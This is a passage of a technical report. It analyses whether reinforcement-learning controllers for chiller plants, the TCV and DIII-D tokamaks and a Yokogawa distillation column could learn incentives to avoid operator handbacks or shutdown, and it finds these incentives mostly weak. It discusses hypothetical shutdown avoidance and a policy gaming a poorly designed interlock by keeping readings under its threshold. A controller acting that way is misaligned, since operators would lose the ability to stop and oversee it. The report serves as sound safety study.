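A handback could affect a decision's label only if it came within 15 minutes after the decision. If an operator disabled BCOOLER at lunchtime because of something it had done at 9 a.m., the label for the 9 a.m. decision would not change.

The length of the interruption also hardly mattered. No label extended past 15 minutes, so the labels would be the same whether Trane restored AI control after half an hour or left it off for a week.

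The controller could use this short horizon because separate rules chose the number of chillers. If the learned controller had also made that choice, it would have needed to predict about two hours ahead. Each handback would then have fallen within the prediction windows of the previous two dozen decisions instead of two or three, and an operator would have had much more time to react to a setting before its window closed. Trane's newer predictive controller must also predict well beyond 15 minutes ahead to cool a building before a price peak. A longer horizon alone would not create a shutdown incentive, as long as the controller calculates its predictions as if it will carry out the whole plan.

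### When a handback cuts a window short

Luo and colleagues do not appear to say how they labelled a training example when BCOOLER lost control before the 15 minutes that the label needed had passed. If BCOOLER chose settings at 9:55 and lost control at 10:00, for example, its records covered only the first five of those minutes. They excluded the two hours after each change of controller, but they describe this exclusion only as part of their analysis of the savings, so it may not have applied to the training data.

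Scheduled handbacks alone left about 1% of BCOOLER's decisions with incomplete windows. A handback at exactly 10:00 affects the decisions made at 9:50 and 9:55, and one at 10:02 affects three decisions, out of the 288 BCOOLER made on each of its days. Over a three-month test, with about 45 days under BCOOLER, that comes to roughly 90 to 135 of 13,000 decisions.

The table compares the labelling methods for a plant that draws 1,000 kW under the rules and 910 kW under BCOOLER, which matches the 9% saving at the university, assuming that power changes as soon as control does. For each method, it gives the label for the 9:55 decision and what that label implies for a setting that raises the chance of an immediate handback by one percentage point.

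| How engineers label the cut window | Label | Effect of one extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Average the full 15 minutes, including the rules' power | 970 kW | Setting looks 0.6 kW worse |
| Average only the five minutes before the handback | 910 kW | None |
| Drop the decision from the data | No label | None |
| Join on the first ten minutes of BCOOLER's next turn | About 910 kW | None on average, but more noise |
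| Divide the energy from the five minutes by 15 minutes | 303 kW | Setting looks 6.1 kW better |

Averaging the full 15 minutes would give BCOOLER a weak incentive to avoid handbacks, because the label would then reflect what the plant did after someone overrode the controller, as the targets of ordinary Sarsa do. BCOOLER would use up to 0.6 kW of extra power, or about 0.07%, to reduce the risk of a handback by one percentage point. At the mixed-use building, where the saving was 13%, it would use up to about 0.9 kW.

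An advantage this small would be hard for the networks to learn. The ranking added one standard deviation of the networks' predictions to each candidate's predicted power, probably more than 0.6 kW for most candidates. To learn the pattern, the networks would have needed many unscheduled handbacks that followed particular settings. Ten such handbacks in a test would have affected only 20 to 30 of 13,000 labels, and changes in weather and cooling load would have moved the other labels by far more. Exploratory settings are the most likely exception, because they were unusual enough to prompt an intervention and rare enough for a few bad labels to matter.

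The true gap may also have been smaller than 90 kW. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each change of controller because the previous controller's effects could carry over. In the first ten minutes after a handback to the rules, the plant was running on water that BCOOLER had already cooled, so it may have used about as much power as it did under BCOOLER, or even less.

A well-tuned fallback would narrow the gap further. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) simulated the cooling of an office building in Brisbane and compared learned controllers with carefully chosen rules. The learned controller beat the best rule by only 1.3% when it adjusted the water going to the cooling towers, and by 0.18% when it adjusted the chilled water. With a 1.3% saving, the 0.6 kW in the table would shrink to less than 0.1 kW. In a third case, cooling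 the building before electricity prices rose, a hand-tuned rule achieved a 12.0% reduction, compared with 5.6% for the learned controller. If a fallback that much better took over within the window, settings that made a handback more likely would receive better labels.

Dividing five minutes of energy by 15 minutes would also favour handbacks, ten times as strongly as the full average would discourage them, because it would treat the plant as using no power after switch-off. This error seems unlikely. Luo and colleagues call their label "time-normalized" average power, which suggests that they divided by the time covered. They also checked their data at length for implausible values, and the error would have made every scheduled handback's label show the plant at a third of its usual power.

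The label could accidentally include data from BCOOLER's next turn. If a program removes the rows from Trane's days before averaging each row with the two after it, the row after 9:55 on Monday is the first one from Wednesday. The label would then mix power readings from both days. Wednesday's readings have nothing to do with Monday's settings, so they would add noise without favouring or penalising a handback.

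Averaging power over only the time before the handback, or dropping the decision from the training data, gives BCOOLER no incentive to seek or avoid handbacks. As with Google's controller, though, dropping decisions would also remove examples of breaches. Each BCOOLER network learned to predict power and the 24 constrained readings from the same rows, but its training error was the sum of a separate error for each prediction. Engineers could therefore have dropped only the power label, and the network could still have learned from the row that those settings had let the water get too warm.

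## DeepMind's magnetic controller for the TCV tokamak

Some endings clearly affected the return when controllers were trained for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, whereas it is unclear whether losing control ever changed BCOOLER's training labels. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated training runs that stopped early, with "a large negative reward", if the plasma or the coils passed certain limits. Training therefore favoured policies that avoided these stops, which may or may not extend to avoiding being switched off by people.

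TCV is a research machine, not an industrial plant. According to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022), it can sustain a plasma for at most three seconds, then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. Physicists choose a plasma shape to study in each experiment, and the researchers trained a policy for each. A policy often runs on the machine for about a second in total.

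### Why the plasma needs constant correction

A tokamak heats hydrogen until the electrons separate from the nuclei, which produces a plasma hotter than the core of the Sun. Coils around the vessel create magnetic fields that hold the plasma away from the walls, and a large electric current flows through the plasma. If the plasma touches the walls, it loses heat and may damage the vessel. Physicists call a sudden loss of the plasma a disruption.

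Plasmas that are taller than they are wide hold their heat better but are unstable. If one drifts slightly upwards, the magnetic forces push it further up. This instability had a growth rate of 150 Hz in one experiment by Degrave and colleagues and over 1.4 kHz in another. Without correction, a small drift would grow about 2.7-fold in 7 milliseconds at the lower rate and in 0.7 milliseconds at the higher one. The TCV controller acts every 0.1 milliseconds, compared with every five minutes for the cooling controllers.

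Engineers conventionally calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate PID loops for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current. A further loop usually corrects the shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so a program must infer it from magnetic measurements during the experiment. Engineers have to redo much of this design whenever the target shape changes.

### One network for nineteen coils

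Degrave and colleagues replaced these loops with a single neural network. It takes in 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the experiment's targets, such as the plasma's current and outline. Its action space consists only of voltages for 19 magnet coils, so it has no action that operates a switch or sends a message to the people running the experiment.

The researchers trained the network entirely in a simulator called FGE, which calculates how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another. They added noise and delays to the simulated sensors. They also varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current distribution from run to run, because nobody knows these exactly in a real experiment. Training ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and generally took one to three days.

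The learning algorithm trains two networks. The critic estimates the return that would follow each action, and the actor (the policy) shifts towards actions with high estimates. The critic is large and has a memory of earlier steps, which helps it infer what the sensors do not measure. The actor is smaller and has no memory, because it must calculate all 19 voltages within 50 microseconds.

Only the actor runs on TCV, with fixed weights. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that nothing computes the reward there. The termination penalty could therefore affect the controller only by shaping its policy during training.

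Every experiment begins under a traditional controller, which holds the newly formed plasma in place. At a preset time, which was 0.0872 seconds into the main demonstration, the learned controller takes over and sets the coil voltages directly, with no PID loop beneath it.

### Results on the real machine

In the main demonstration, the controller stabilised the plasma current at 110 kA and then raised it to 150 kA. It stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres vertically and detached it from the wall before returning it to its original shape and reducing the current. The typical errors were 0.62 kA in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, within the 5 kA and 2 centimetres that the researchers considered reasonable.

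Other policies produced a plasma nearly twice as tall as wide and one with a shape proposed for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction. Another produced a "snowflake", which spreads the plasma's exhaust over several points on the wall. One policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

When the researchers specified only the plasma's position and current, training produced a round plasma, which does not have the vertical instability. A round plasma is easier to control and so less likely to hit a limit that ends the episode early, so a termination penalty would favour it. But the ordinary reward would favour it too, because a round plasma is easier to hold in position, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

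### What ended a simulated run

A simulated run ended when it met a termination condition or reached a time limit. Degrave and colleagues mention limits on the coil currents and on the edge safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field winds around the plasma and indicates how stable the plasma is. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) gives three examples of termination conditions: currents over their limits, a plasma too far from its target, and a simulator that could not solve its equations. The simulator checked the conditions five times for every decision the policy made.

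The penalty therefore covered more than physical failures. Degrave and colleagues knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, and used rewards and terminations to keep the policy away from them. A real plasma might survive in a state where the simulator's equations have no solution. The policy could not distinguish dangerous states from those the simulator merely handled badly, and training gave it an incentive to avoid both.

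The reward at each step measured how close the plasma was to its targets, with extra weight on whichever target it was missing most. The researchers scaled it so that one second of perfect control earned 100. The controller made 10,000 decisions per second, so a perfect step earned 0.01. The discount factor was 0.99, so perfect control that continued indefinitely had a value of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99), or 1.

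The effective horizon was about 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds. A reward 10 milliseconds ahead kept 37% of its weight, and one 46 milliseconds ahead kept 1%. Rewards over a one-second run could total 100, but the discounted return from any one step could not exceed 1.

The main text does not give the size of the penalty, so the table shows the effect of several possible sizes, assuming that no reward counts after termination. The last column shows how far in the future a guaranteed termination could be and still reduce the return by as much as losing the reward for one perfect step now.

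| Penalty | Return lost if a perfect run ends now | How far ahead the loss still equals one perfect step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 46 ms |
| 1 | 2 | 53 ms |
| 10 | 11 | 70 ms |
| 100 | 101 | 92 ms |

The first row shows that the return would favour avoiding termination even without a penalty. The ordinary reward was never negative, so ending early could only remove reward, whereas in the earlier cooling example it looked like a saving.

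A larger penalty makes the policy more cautious but hardly extends its horizon. Suppose a change in the coil voltages would add 0.001 to the reward at each step, raising the return by 0.1 over the whole horizon, but would also add one percentage point to the chance of termination 10 milliseconds later. The extra risk would reduce the expected return by 0.04 with a penalty of 10 and by 0.37 with a penalty of 100, so the change is worth making only with the smaller penalty.

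A ten-millisecond horizon is long enough to cover the fastest instabilities. In that time, an uncorrected drift would grow about 4.5-fold at the lower of the two growth rates and more than a million-fold at the higher one. The horizon is less suited to slower problems. If a coil current approached its limit over several hundred milliseconds, the penalty would have almost no effect on the return until the last tens of milliseconds. The reward also included terms for some of the coil currents, which could steer the policy away from such a problem earlier.

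### The time limit

Most simulated runs had a time limit of one second. Some lasted half a second, and those with two plasmas lasted 0.2 seconds. The penalty applied only when the policy triggered a termination, so reaching the time limit brought no penalty.

Degrave and colleagues do not say whether training treated the time limit as a termination or a truncation. In their follow-up, Tracey and colleagues define a return that stops at the last step of the run, and they list a step limit among the possible triggers for termination. This suggests that training treated the time limit as a termination, but the definition is general, and the program may have handled the limit differently.

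The error would have been small in either case. If the program treated the time limit as a termination and the controller could not tell how much time was left, the estimated value of perfect control would fall from 1 to about 0.99 in a one-second run and to about 0.95 in a 0.2-second run.

The policy was not given the time, but it could partly infer it from its targets, which changed on a fixed schedule. It could therefore have learned to ignore what would happen just after the run ended, as the simulated robot Hopper did when it threw itself forward before a deadline. With a 10-millisecond horizon, this would mostly affect the last few tens of milliseconds of the run. Training gave the policy no incentive to try to postpone the time limit, because no coil voltage could change it.

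### An operator's stop

The training that Degrave and colleagues describe does not appear to have included an operator's stop. In their account, simulated runs ended only when they reached a limit or their scheduled end. Nobody interrupted a healthy plasma and no fallback controller took over, so the agent could not increase its return by making a person less likely to intervene.

*Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023) lists "Keep the plasma alive" as the first goal of reward design. In the simulator, losing the plasma ended the controller's run, so a policy that preserved the plasma also stayed in control. If the simulator had included a fallback controller that could keep the plasma going, the plasma could have survived without the learned controller staying in control. The learned controller's return after handing over control would then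 have depended on whether rewards collected under the fallback counted, as it did at the invented cooling plant.

Even if the researchers had included operators' stops and penalised them, the controller's short horizon would have made the penalty almost irrelevant. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, which is 2,000 steps for this controller. A penalty that far ahead is discounted to about two billionths of its value. With a penalty of 100, preventing an otherwise certain stop would be worth about 0.0000002, compared with 0.01 for one perfect step.

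An automatic protection system can react much faster than a human operator. If it ended the run one millisecond after a bad action, the penalty would keep 90% of its weight. Simulating such a system during training could therefore strongly affect the policy, unlike simulating an operator.

### The planned ramp-down

The last task in the main demonstration was to return the plasma to its original shape and reduce its current from 150 kA to 70 kA, so that it could "shut down safely". Physicists call this reduction in current a ramp-down. In DeepMind's account, the controller steered the plasma back to the top of the vessel, where it was "safely destroyed".

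The controller earned reward for carrying out the ramp-down, which prepared the plasma for shutdown, because the falling current was one of its targets. If it had kept the current at 150 kA when the target was 70 kA, the error would have been 80 kA, sixteen times the accuracy the researchers wanted. The current would then have been the worst-controlled quantity and would have lowered the whole reward.

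The controller earned reward for following its targets, and people had included a safe ending among them. This did not give it a general preference for being switched off. If the schedule had held the current at 150 kA throughout, the controller would have earned the same kind of reward for keeping it there.

Degrave and colleagues planned the end of the main demonstration in advance. They compiled the whole schedule of targets into the program before the experiment, so nothing in the policy's training made it responsive to a new decision to stop. They do not describe how an operator could cut a TCV experiment short, or a handback to the conventional controller after the ramp-down. They suggest that future versions could receive targets while running. An operator could then request an early ramp-down by changing the targets, and the policy would have been trained to follow such changes.

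### Disruptions and the case for a fallback

Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy to avoid termination did not guarantee that it would avoid disruptions on the real machine. If a tokamak cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they advise having a separate layer of protection during experiments, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

If engineers add this protection after training, the fixed policy will not have learned to avoid triggering it. If they include it in the simulator as another termination with a penalty, training will favour policies that rarely trigger it. This is usually desirable, because the best way to avoid triggering an interlock is to keep the plasma within safe limits.

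If the interlock measured the danger poorly, a policy penalized in simulation for tripping it might keep the measured quantity just below its threshold while the real danger grew. For example, an interlock based on a coil current might not detect a plasma drifting towards the wall. This is a reason to base the simulated penalty on the plasma's true state, which the simulator computes, and not only on the readings available to the interlock.

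Tracey and colleagues describe a disruption under a learned controller. In a snowflake experiment, the policy had to bring together two X-points, places where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. It reduced the distance between them from 34 to 6.7 centimetres, close to the planned shape. But the vertical oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.5778 seconds after the policy took control.

The policy received no penalty for the disruption, because nothing computes rewards on TCV. It had already run for more than 5,700 steps, many times its effective horizon. The failure shows that a penalty in simulation can guarantee little when the simulator does not fully match the machine.

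Both papers suggest that researchers could later fine-tune policies with experimental data. The researchers would then have to decide which endings of real experiments to record as terminations.

### What the follow-up changed

Tracey and colleagues set out to make the controllers more accurate and quicker to train. They changed several parts of the reward but reported no change to the termination penalty.

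One change made the reward for the plasma's shape more demanding. The original reward reached its maximum when the error was 0.5 centimetres or less, and fell to a tenth of the maximum at 5 centimetres. The new one reached its maximum only at zero error and fell to a tenth at 2.5 centimetres. In simulations of a simple task, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

The improvement did not carry over fully to TCV. A policy trained with the stricter reward had a shape error of 0.86 centimetres there, compared with 0.70 for one trained with the old reward on the same updated software. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training. Behaviour on the machine can therefore differ from what the training reward favours, so a policy's real behaviour is harder to predict from its termination penalty.

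The researchers also shortened many of the training runs by dividing the experiment into chunks and starting some simulators at the beginning of each. The simulator took about five hours to produce a full run of 10,000 steps, so a policy that started from the beginning spent a long time on the early stages before reaching the later ones. With three chunks, training reached a score of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

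Chunking puts artificial endings in the middle of the experiment. A policy might learn to drive the coil currents too hard near the end of one chunk, because the currents would be reset before the next. A time limit creates the same problem, except that on TCV the experiment would continue past the point where the simulated run had stopped.

Tracey and colleagues raised this possibility but found no sign of it in simulation or in an experiment on TCV. They think training on full-length runs corrected the problem. They generally had success when a quarter to half of the simulators ran the whole experiment.

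The policies remained specialised. When the researchers moved the target plasma down by 2 centimetres, an existing policy's score fell from 98.5 to 97.3, but a 20-centimetre move reduced it to 33.5. Researchers who want a very different plasma are therefore likely to train another policy, and the old one cannot affect that decision.

### Learned control on other tokamaks

Later projects differ in how they score runs that end early. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Simulated runs ended if the plasma was more than 16 centimetres from its target, but the paper describes no separate penalty for ending early.

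The DIII-D policies acted every millisecond in training, with a discount factor of 0.9. Subbotin and colleagues calculate a planning horizon of 10 milliseconds, the same as for the TCV controller. The maximum reward was 1 per step, so perfect control had a value of 10.

The shape reward is 0.1 at an error of 8 centimetres and about 0.006 at 16 centimetres. A controller that kept the plasma just inside the limit would therefore receive less than 0.06 in discounted reward. Ending the run mattered mainly because it removed the chance of recovery, which could be worth nearly 10.

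The learning method complicates this calculation by adding a term that favours varied actions and can be negative when a policy's actions vary little. With 18 coil commands, each on a scale from −1 to 1 and with a standard deviation of 0.1, the term would be about −3.2 per step under the published settings. That would outweigh the shape reward, so ending early could score higher than continuing.

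The published learning target has no separate term for termination, so it does not show how the program handled termination. However, the trained policies received about 70% to 80% of the maximum reward for a full-length run, so they evidently had not learned to end runs early.

On DIII-D, the learned controller can take over in the middle of an experiment, so the researchers tested it at the end of other teams' experiments without affecting those teams' work. In one test it ran for three seconds, although its training runs had lasted at most one second. A fast conventional controller for vertical position could stay on alongside it, and switching that controller off during the test did not noticeably worsen control.

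For future power plants, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and activating machine protection whenever the plasma leaves it. Shutdown would then depend on the state of the plasma, regardless of what the learned policy commanded.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* describes a policy that researchers trained in a simulator and tested on EAST, a tokamak in China. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on magnetic control for the Chinese tokamaks HL-3 and EXL-50U. DeepMind has been working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a tokamak the company is building in the United States.

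DeepMind's plasma simulator TORAX, released in 2024, is also available to other researchers. Choi, Nam and Seo used it in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) to train a controller for a simulated ITER-scale plasma. The controller adjusts the plasma's current, heating power and height-to-width ratio every half second. A run ends early if the simulator fails or the plasma's stored energy leaves a set range.

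The maximum reward in this study is 1 per step, and a failed step receives −1, so the penalty cancels only one perfect step. At any discount factor above 0.5, a controller performing perfectly would lose more from the missing future rewards than from the penalty. No run ended early in the tests of the finished policy.

The half-second steps are 5,000 times as long as those of the TCV controller. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the effective horizon would be ten steps, or five seconds. An operator could respond to the controller's actions within that time, so a stop could affect the return if engineers included stops in training and penalised them. Choi and colleagues do not describe any such stops in their simulations.

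## Yokogawa's controller at the JSR butadiene column

The controller at the JSR plant learned in a simulator, as the tokamak policies did, but it ran for weeks rather than about a second. People in the control room had plenty of time to watch it and consider stopping it. Yokogawa and its customer have described those weeks in press releases, interviews and talks, but have published much less about what the controller learned to maximise.

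### Two valves that operators set by hand

The column is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature, so a small change in heat or liquid level can spoil the separation.

The column gets heat from boiler steam and from the waste heat of other processes at the plant. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the supply of waste heat varies, so operators had to balance the two sources. Using more waste heat saves steam but exposes the column to fluctuations in the processes that produce it. When the heat drops, less liquid boils away and the liquid level rises. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature disturb the column as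 well.

Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Yokogawa does not say what flows through each valve. Plant staff told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time and that the workload was heavy. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company chose this column because it did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked well.

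The same choice meant that an operator who switched off this controller would have to go back to adjusting the valves by hand, whereas Google's and Trane's cooling plants had automatic rules to fall back on.

### From simulator to direct control

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. Yokogawa's engineers modelled the plant in OmegaLand, a simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary, and the algorithm learned there. Yokogawa wrote in 2022 that the model came from the plant's design information, while Control Global reports that the team used actual plant data. Both could be true, since engineers can build a model from design documents and then adjust it to match measurements.

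The engineers checked the trained model against plant data and looked at how it would have responded to past problems. According to Sakura, they went back to training if the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

Operators then spent six months reviewing the controller's suggestions and typing in the ones they accepted, so they could reject a single move without switching anything off. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

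Direct control began on 17 January 2022. The controller sent its valve settings to Yokogawa's CENTUM VP, the plant's existing distributed control system. The run ended on 21 February, after 840 hours, when the plant closed for scheduled maintenance. Hasegawa writes that the trial would count as a success only if the AI controlled the column for at least 30 days before that closure.

### What the published results measure

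Yokogawa reported that the column made only products that met the required standard during the 35 days, and that "basically, no human intervention was required." Control Global states more firmly that there was no manual takeover.

Staff later said the model kept the level within 5% of its target and that they hoped to narrow this to about 2%. The companies have not said how closely operators held the level by hand, so the 5% figure does not show how much the controller improved on manual control.

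In March 2023, after a test of almost a year, Yokogawa reported that the controller had cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C during the test. Yokogawa explained in a footnote that the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than all the steam the column used. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and one of its subsidiaries, leave out that qualification and give 40% as the saving for the whole column.

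Yokogawa gives only the percentage, without the quantity of steam or the dates of the manual baseline, so an outsider cannot check whether the plant had more waste heat available during the test than before it.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the supplier and its customer. Even the professor who praised the results in both press releases, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, helped develop the algorithm. The customer, ENEOS Materials, has kept the controller for more than four years although it could have returned to manual control at any time, which is better evidence than its praise.

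### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa calls the algorithm Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the algorithm grew out of robotics. Matsubara's laboratory had developed an earlier version, KDPP, to quickly train robots with many moving parts. Yokogawa and the institute then adapted it for chemical plants.

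*Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced the adapted algorithm. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) then tested a close variant. Both papers concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant, not the butadiene column. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), which also used a vinyl acetate simulator, lists eight plant sections, including a reactor, an absorber and a distillation column. The plant recycles ethylene and acetic acid, so a disturbance in one section can return to it through the others.

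Like other value-based methods, the algorithm estimates the discounted return that follows each action. It differs in how far it lets the policy move after each round of learning. A method that simply picks the action with the best estimate can change its behaviour completely because of one misleading run. Dynamic policy programming penalises the distance between the old policy and the new one. The effect of such a penalty can be written as:

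new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated return)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η sets how quickly the policy changes. Suppose a controller has five possible valve moves and starts by choosing each 20% of the time. The estimates put one move 1 point ahead of the other four. With η = 0.5, the probability of choosing that move rises to 29%. If the next round puts the same move 1 point behind, the probability falls back to 20%. If instead the first ten rounds all put it 1 point ahead, the probability reaches 97%. Errors that vary from round to round tend to cancel, while a consistent advantage accumulates.

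The word "kernel" refers to how the algorithm estimates the return in a state that isn't in its records. It compares the new state with the recorded ones and gives more weight to those that are similar. If a tank's level is 29%, for example, what happened at 28% and 30% is a better guide to the likely return than what happened at 80%. The comparison becomes slow when there are many records or sensors, so Zhu and colleagues used an approximation called Fastfood, which needs less computation.

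"Factorial" refers to the way Zhu and colleagues factorise the action space, broadly by breaking one large choice into smaller ones. Two valves with five possible moves each have 25 combinations, and ten such valves have nearly 9.8 million. If the algorithm scores each valve's moves separately, ten valves need only 50 scores.

On the simulated plant, the variant learned a stable policy without being given a model of the process. It increased production and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) later worked on making learning less sensitive to its tuning parameters, again on the vinyl acetate process.

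Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that the algorithm needs only around 30 learning trials because Yokogawa builds its knowledge of plant control into the algorithm. Each trial is a whole training run with many decisions.

### Three water tanks with a published reward

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a smaller trial of this kind by Yokogawa and the Nara institute. It used KDPP, the version without factored actions, on a real training rig with three water tanks. A pump lifts water into the top tank, and the water drains through the middle tank into the bottom one. The controller had to keep the bottom tank 30% full by moving one valve at the top, so each move took time to affect the level.

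Every two seconds the controller could leave the valve alone or change its opening by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. Its reward at each step was:

reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The reward is 3 at the target level, 2.5 if the level is 5 percentage points too high or too low, 0 if the tank is empty, and −4 if it is completely full. Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps, after which the program updated the policy. Training took 30 trials, or 6,000 decisions, and lasted about four hours.

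Results varied widely between repeated experiments when the controller read the rig's six measurements once per step. With four readings per step, it brought the level within 5% of the target after 82 seconds on average and kept it there. A PID controller took 208 seconds because it overshot. Takami and colleagues had tuned it by a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the difference.

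The published reward allows a rough calculation of V_on − V_off, the difference in return between keeping the learned controller on and switching to the fallback. After settling, the learned controller held an average level of 31.36% and the PID controller 29.96%. If each had stayed at its average, the learned controller would have earned 2.86 per step and the PID controller almost 3, so switching to the PID controller at that point would have slightly increased the return. While the tank was still filling, the learned controller had the advantage because it reached the target sooner. Nobody changed controllers in the middle of a trial, so the training data contained no examples of switching to compare with keeping the learned controller on.

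### What is known about the column's own training

Yokogawa does not appear to have published the reward, discount factor or episode length it used for the column. The table compares what is known about the two controllers.

| | Three-tank rig | JSR column |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Three levels, two flows and the valve opening, each read four times per step | Include the outdoor temperature; full list unpublished |
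| Actions | Five possible changes to one valve | Settings for two valves; permitted changes unpublished |
| Reward | Closeness of the bottom tank to 30% | Formula unpublished; the aims were a steady level, good product and use of waste heat |
| Discount factor | Between 0 and 1; value not given | Unpublished |
| Length of a training run | 200 steps, or 400 seconds | Unpublished |
| Number of training runs | 30 | About 30 |
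| Where the policy learned | On the real rig | In a simulator |

Matsubara said in 2023 that the key to reinforcement learning is designing the reward function, and that knowledge of process control had to go into it. That makes the missing formula more important. The engineers had to combine several aims and decide, for example, how much extra steam a steadier level was worth, but nobody outside the project can see what they chose.

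In Gopalakrishnan's general description of the algorithm, an agent earns reward for moving towards the desired outcome and is penalised for moving away from it or beyond set boundaries. Gopalakrishnan does not say whether crossing a boundary also ends the simulated run, as it did for the TCV tokamak. If it did for the column, training would have favoured avoiding conditions that could trip an interlock at the real plant. The controller would then have stayed in charge more often as a side effect of keeping the column within its limits.

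The undisclosed horizon matters just as much. Suppose an operator takes five minutes to notice an odd valve movement, phone a colleague and stop the controller. With two-second steps, as on the tank rig, the stop is 150 steps away, and a reward that far ahead keeps 22% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.99 and practically none at 0.9. If the column's controller chose its settings once a minute, the stop would be only five steps away, and the reward would keep 95% of its weight at 0.99 and 59% at 0.9. Yokogawa has not released the numbers needed to tell whether a stop by an operator would fall well inside the horizon or far beyond it.

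### How operators could stop it, and why some phoned first

The engineers added the controller to a plant that already had several layers of protection. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits restricted what the controller could do, and the control system's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. CENTUM VP also works with the plant's emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. The companies planned how staff would respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

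Operators could stop the AI at will, and they had less need to hurry than tokamak operators. When people set the valves, they adjusted them about every 15 minutes, so the column could evidently go that long without a new instruction in ordinary conditions. When Hydrocarbon Processing asked whether the plant still needed its staff, Kanokogi said that people had to keep monitoring from the control room, as they do with PID control.

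The staff member who took the operators' calls about stopping the AI recalled that its unfamiliar valve movements made the operators a little nervous at first. If Control Global is right that there was no manual takeover, none of these calls led the operators to take back control.

The calls are the clearest evidence from the three deployments that a learned controller's actions affected how close people came to switching it off. They also show that operators who are allowed to stop a controller may not feel entirely free to do so, since these operators asked a colleague first.

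People at the plant had reasons to leave the controller running. A stop would have brought back the manual work, and a badly timed one could have broken the project's run of 30 consecutive days. The staff member did not say what answer the operators got or whether the 30-day target influenced it. But a trial that counts uninterrupted days as success gives the people running it an incentive to avoid interruptions, even if the controller has none. The plant could have reduced that pressure by telling operators they never needed to ask and by not counting a precautionary stop as a failure.

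Staff said that operators have become comfortable with the controller over time and can learn new techniques from watching its valve movements. Operators can therefore become less likely to switch off a policy as they get used to it, even if the policy itself hasn't changed.

### Whether a stop could reach the policy

The evidence suggests that the policy stayed fixed while it ran the column. Gopalakrishnan says Yokogawa trains its agents away from the plant and then installs them. Donepudi and colleagues write that the model resumed work after a routine plant shutdown without retraining. They also compare the algorithm to an engineer who is "constantly learning", but in the workflow they describe, a model is trained at Yokogawa's office and the finished version is installed at the customer's site. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, describes it as a general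 advantage of reinforcement learning that most of the computation takes place before the policy goes into use.

If the policy was fixed, it would have resumed unchanged after any stop. None of the accounts describes simulated operators stopping the controller during training, so the answer to the first of the four questions, whether training included switch-off, is probably no for stops by operators. The simulator may have included interlocks.

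Engineers could still carry information from the plant back into training. Yokogawa says that when they chose changes for a new version, which started work in April 2022, they considered how the controller had behaved and what ENEOS Materials had found in its data. Yokogawa does not say whether they changed the reward, the simulator or something else, or whether the operators' worries played any part.

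Yokogawa's 2023 release, Matsubara, and the article by Donepudi and colleagues instead describe a model that stayed in use unchanged. Perhaps the old model worked when the plant restarted, but the engineers replaced it soon afterwards. In that case, the 40% steam saving may come mostly from the revised model rather than the one that ran for 35 days.

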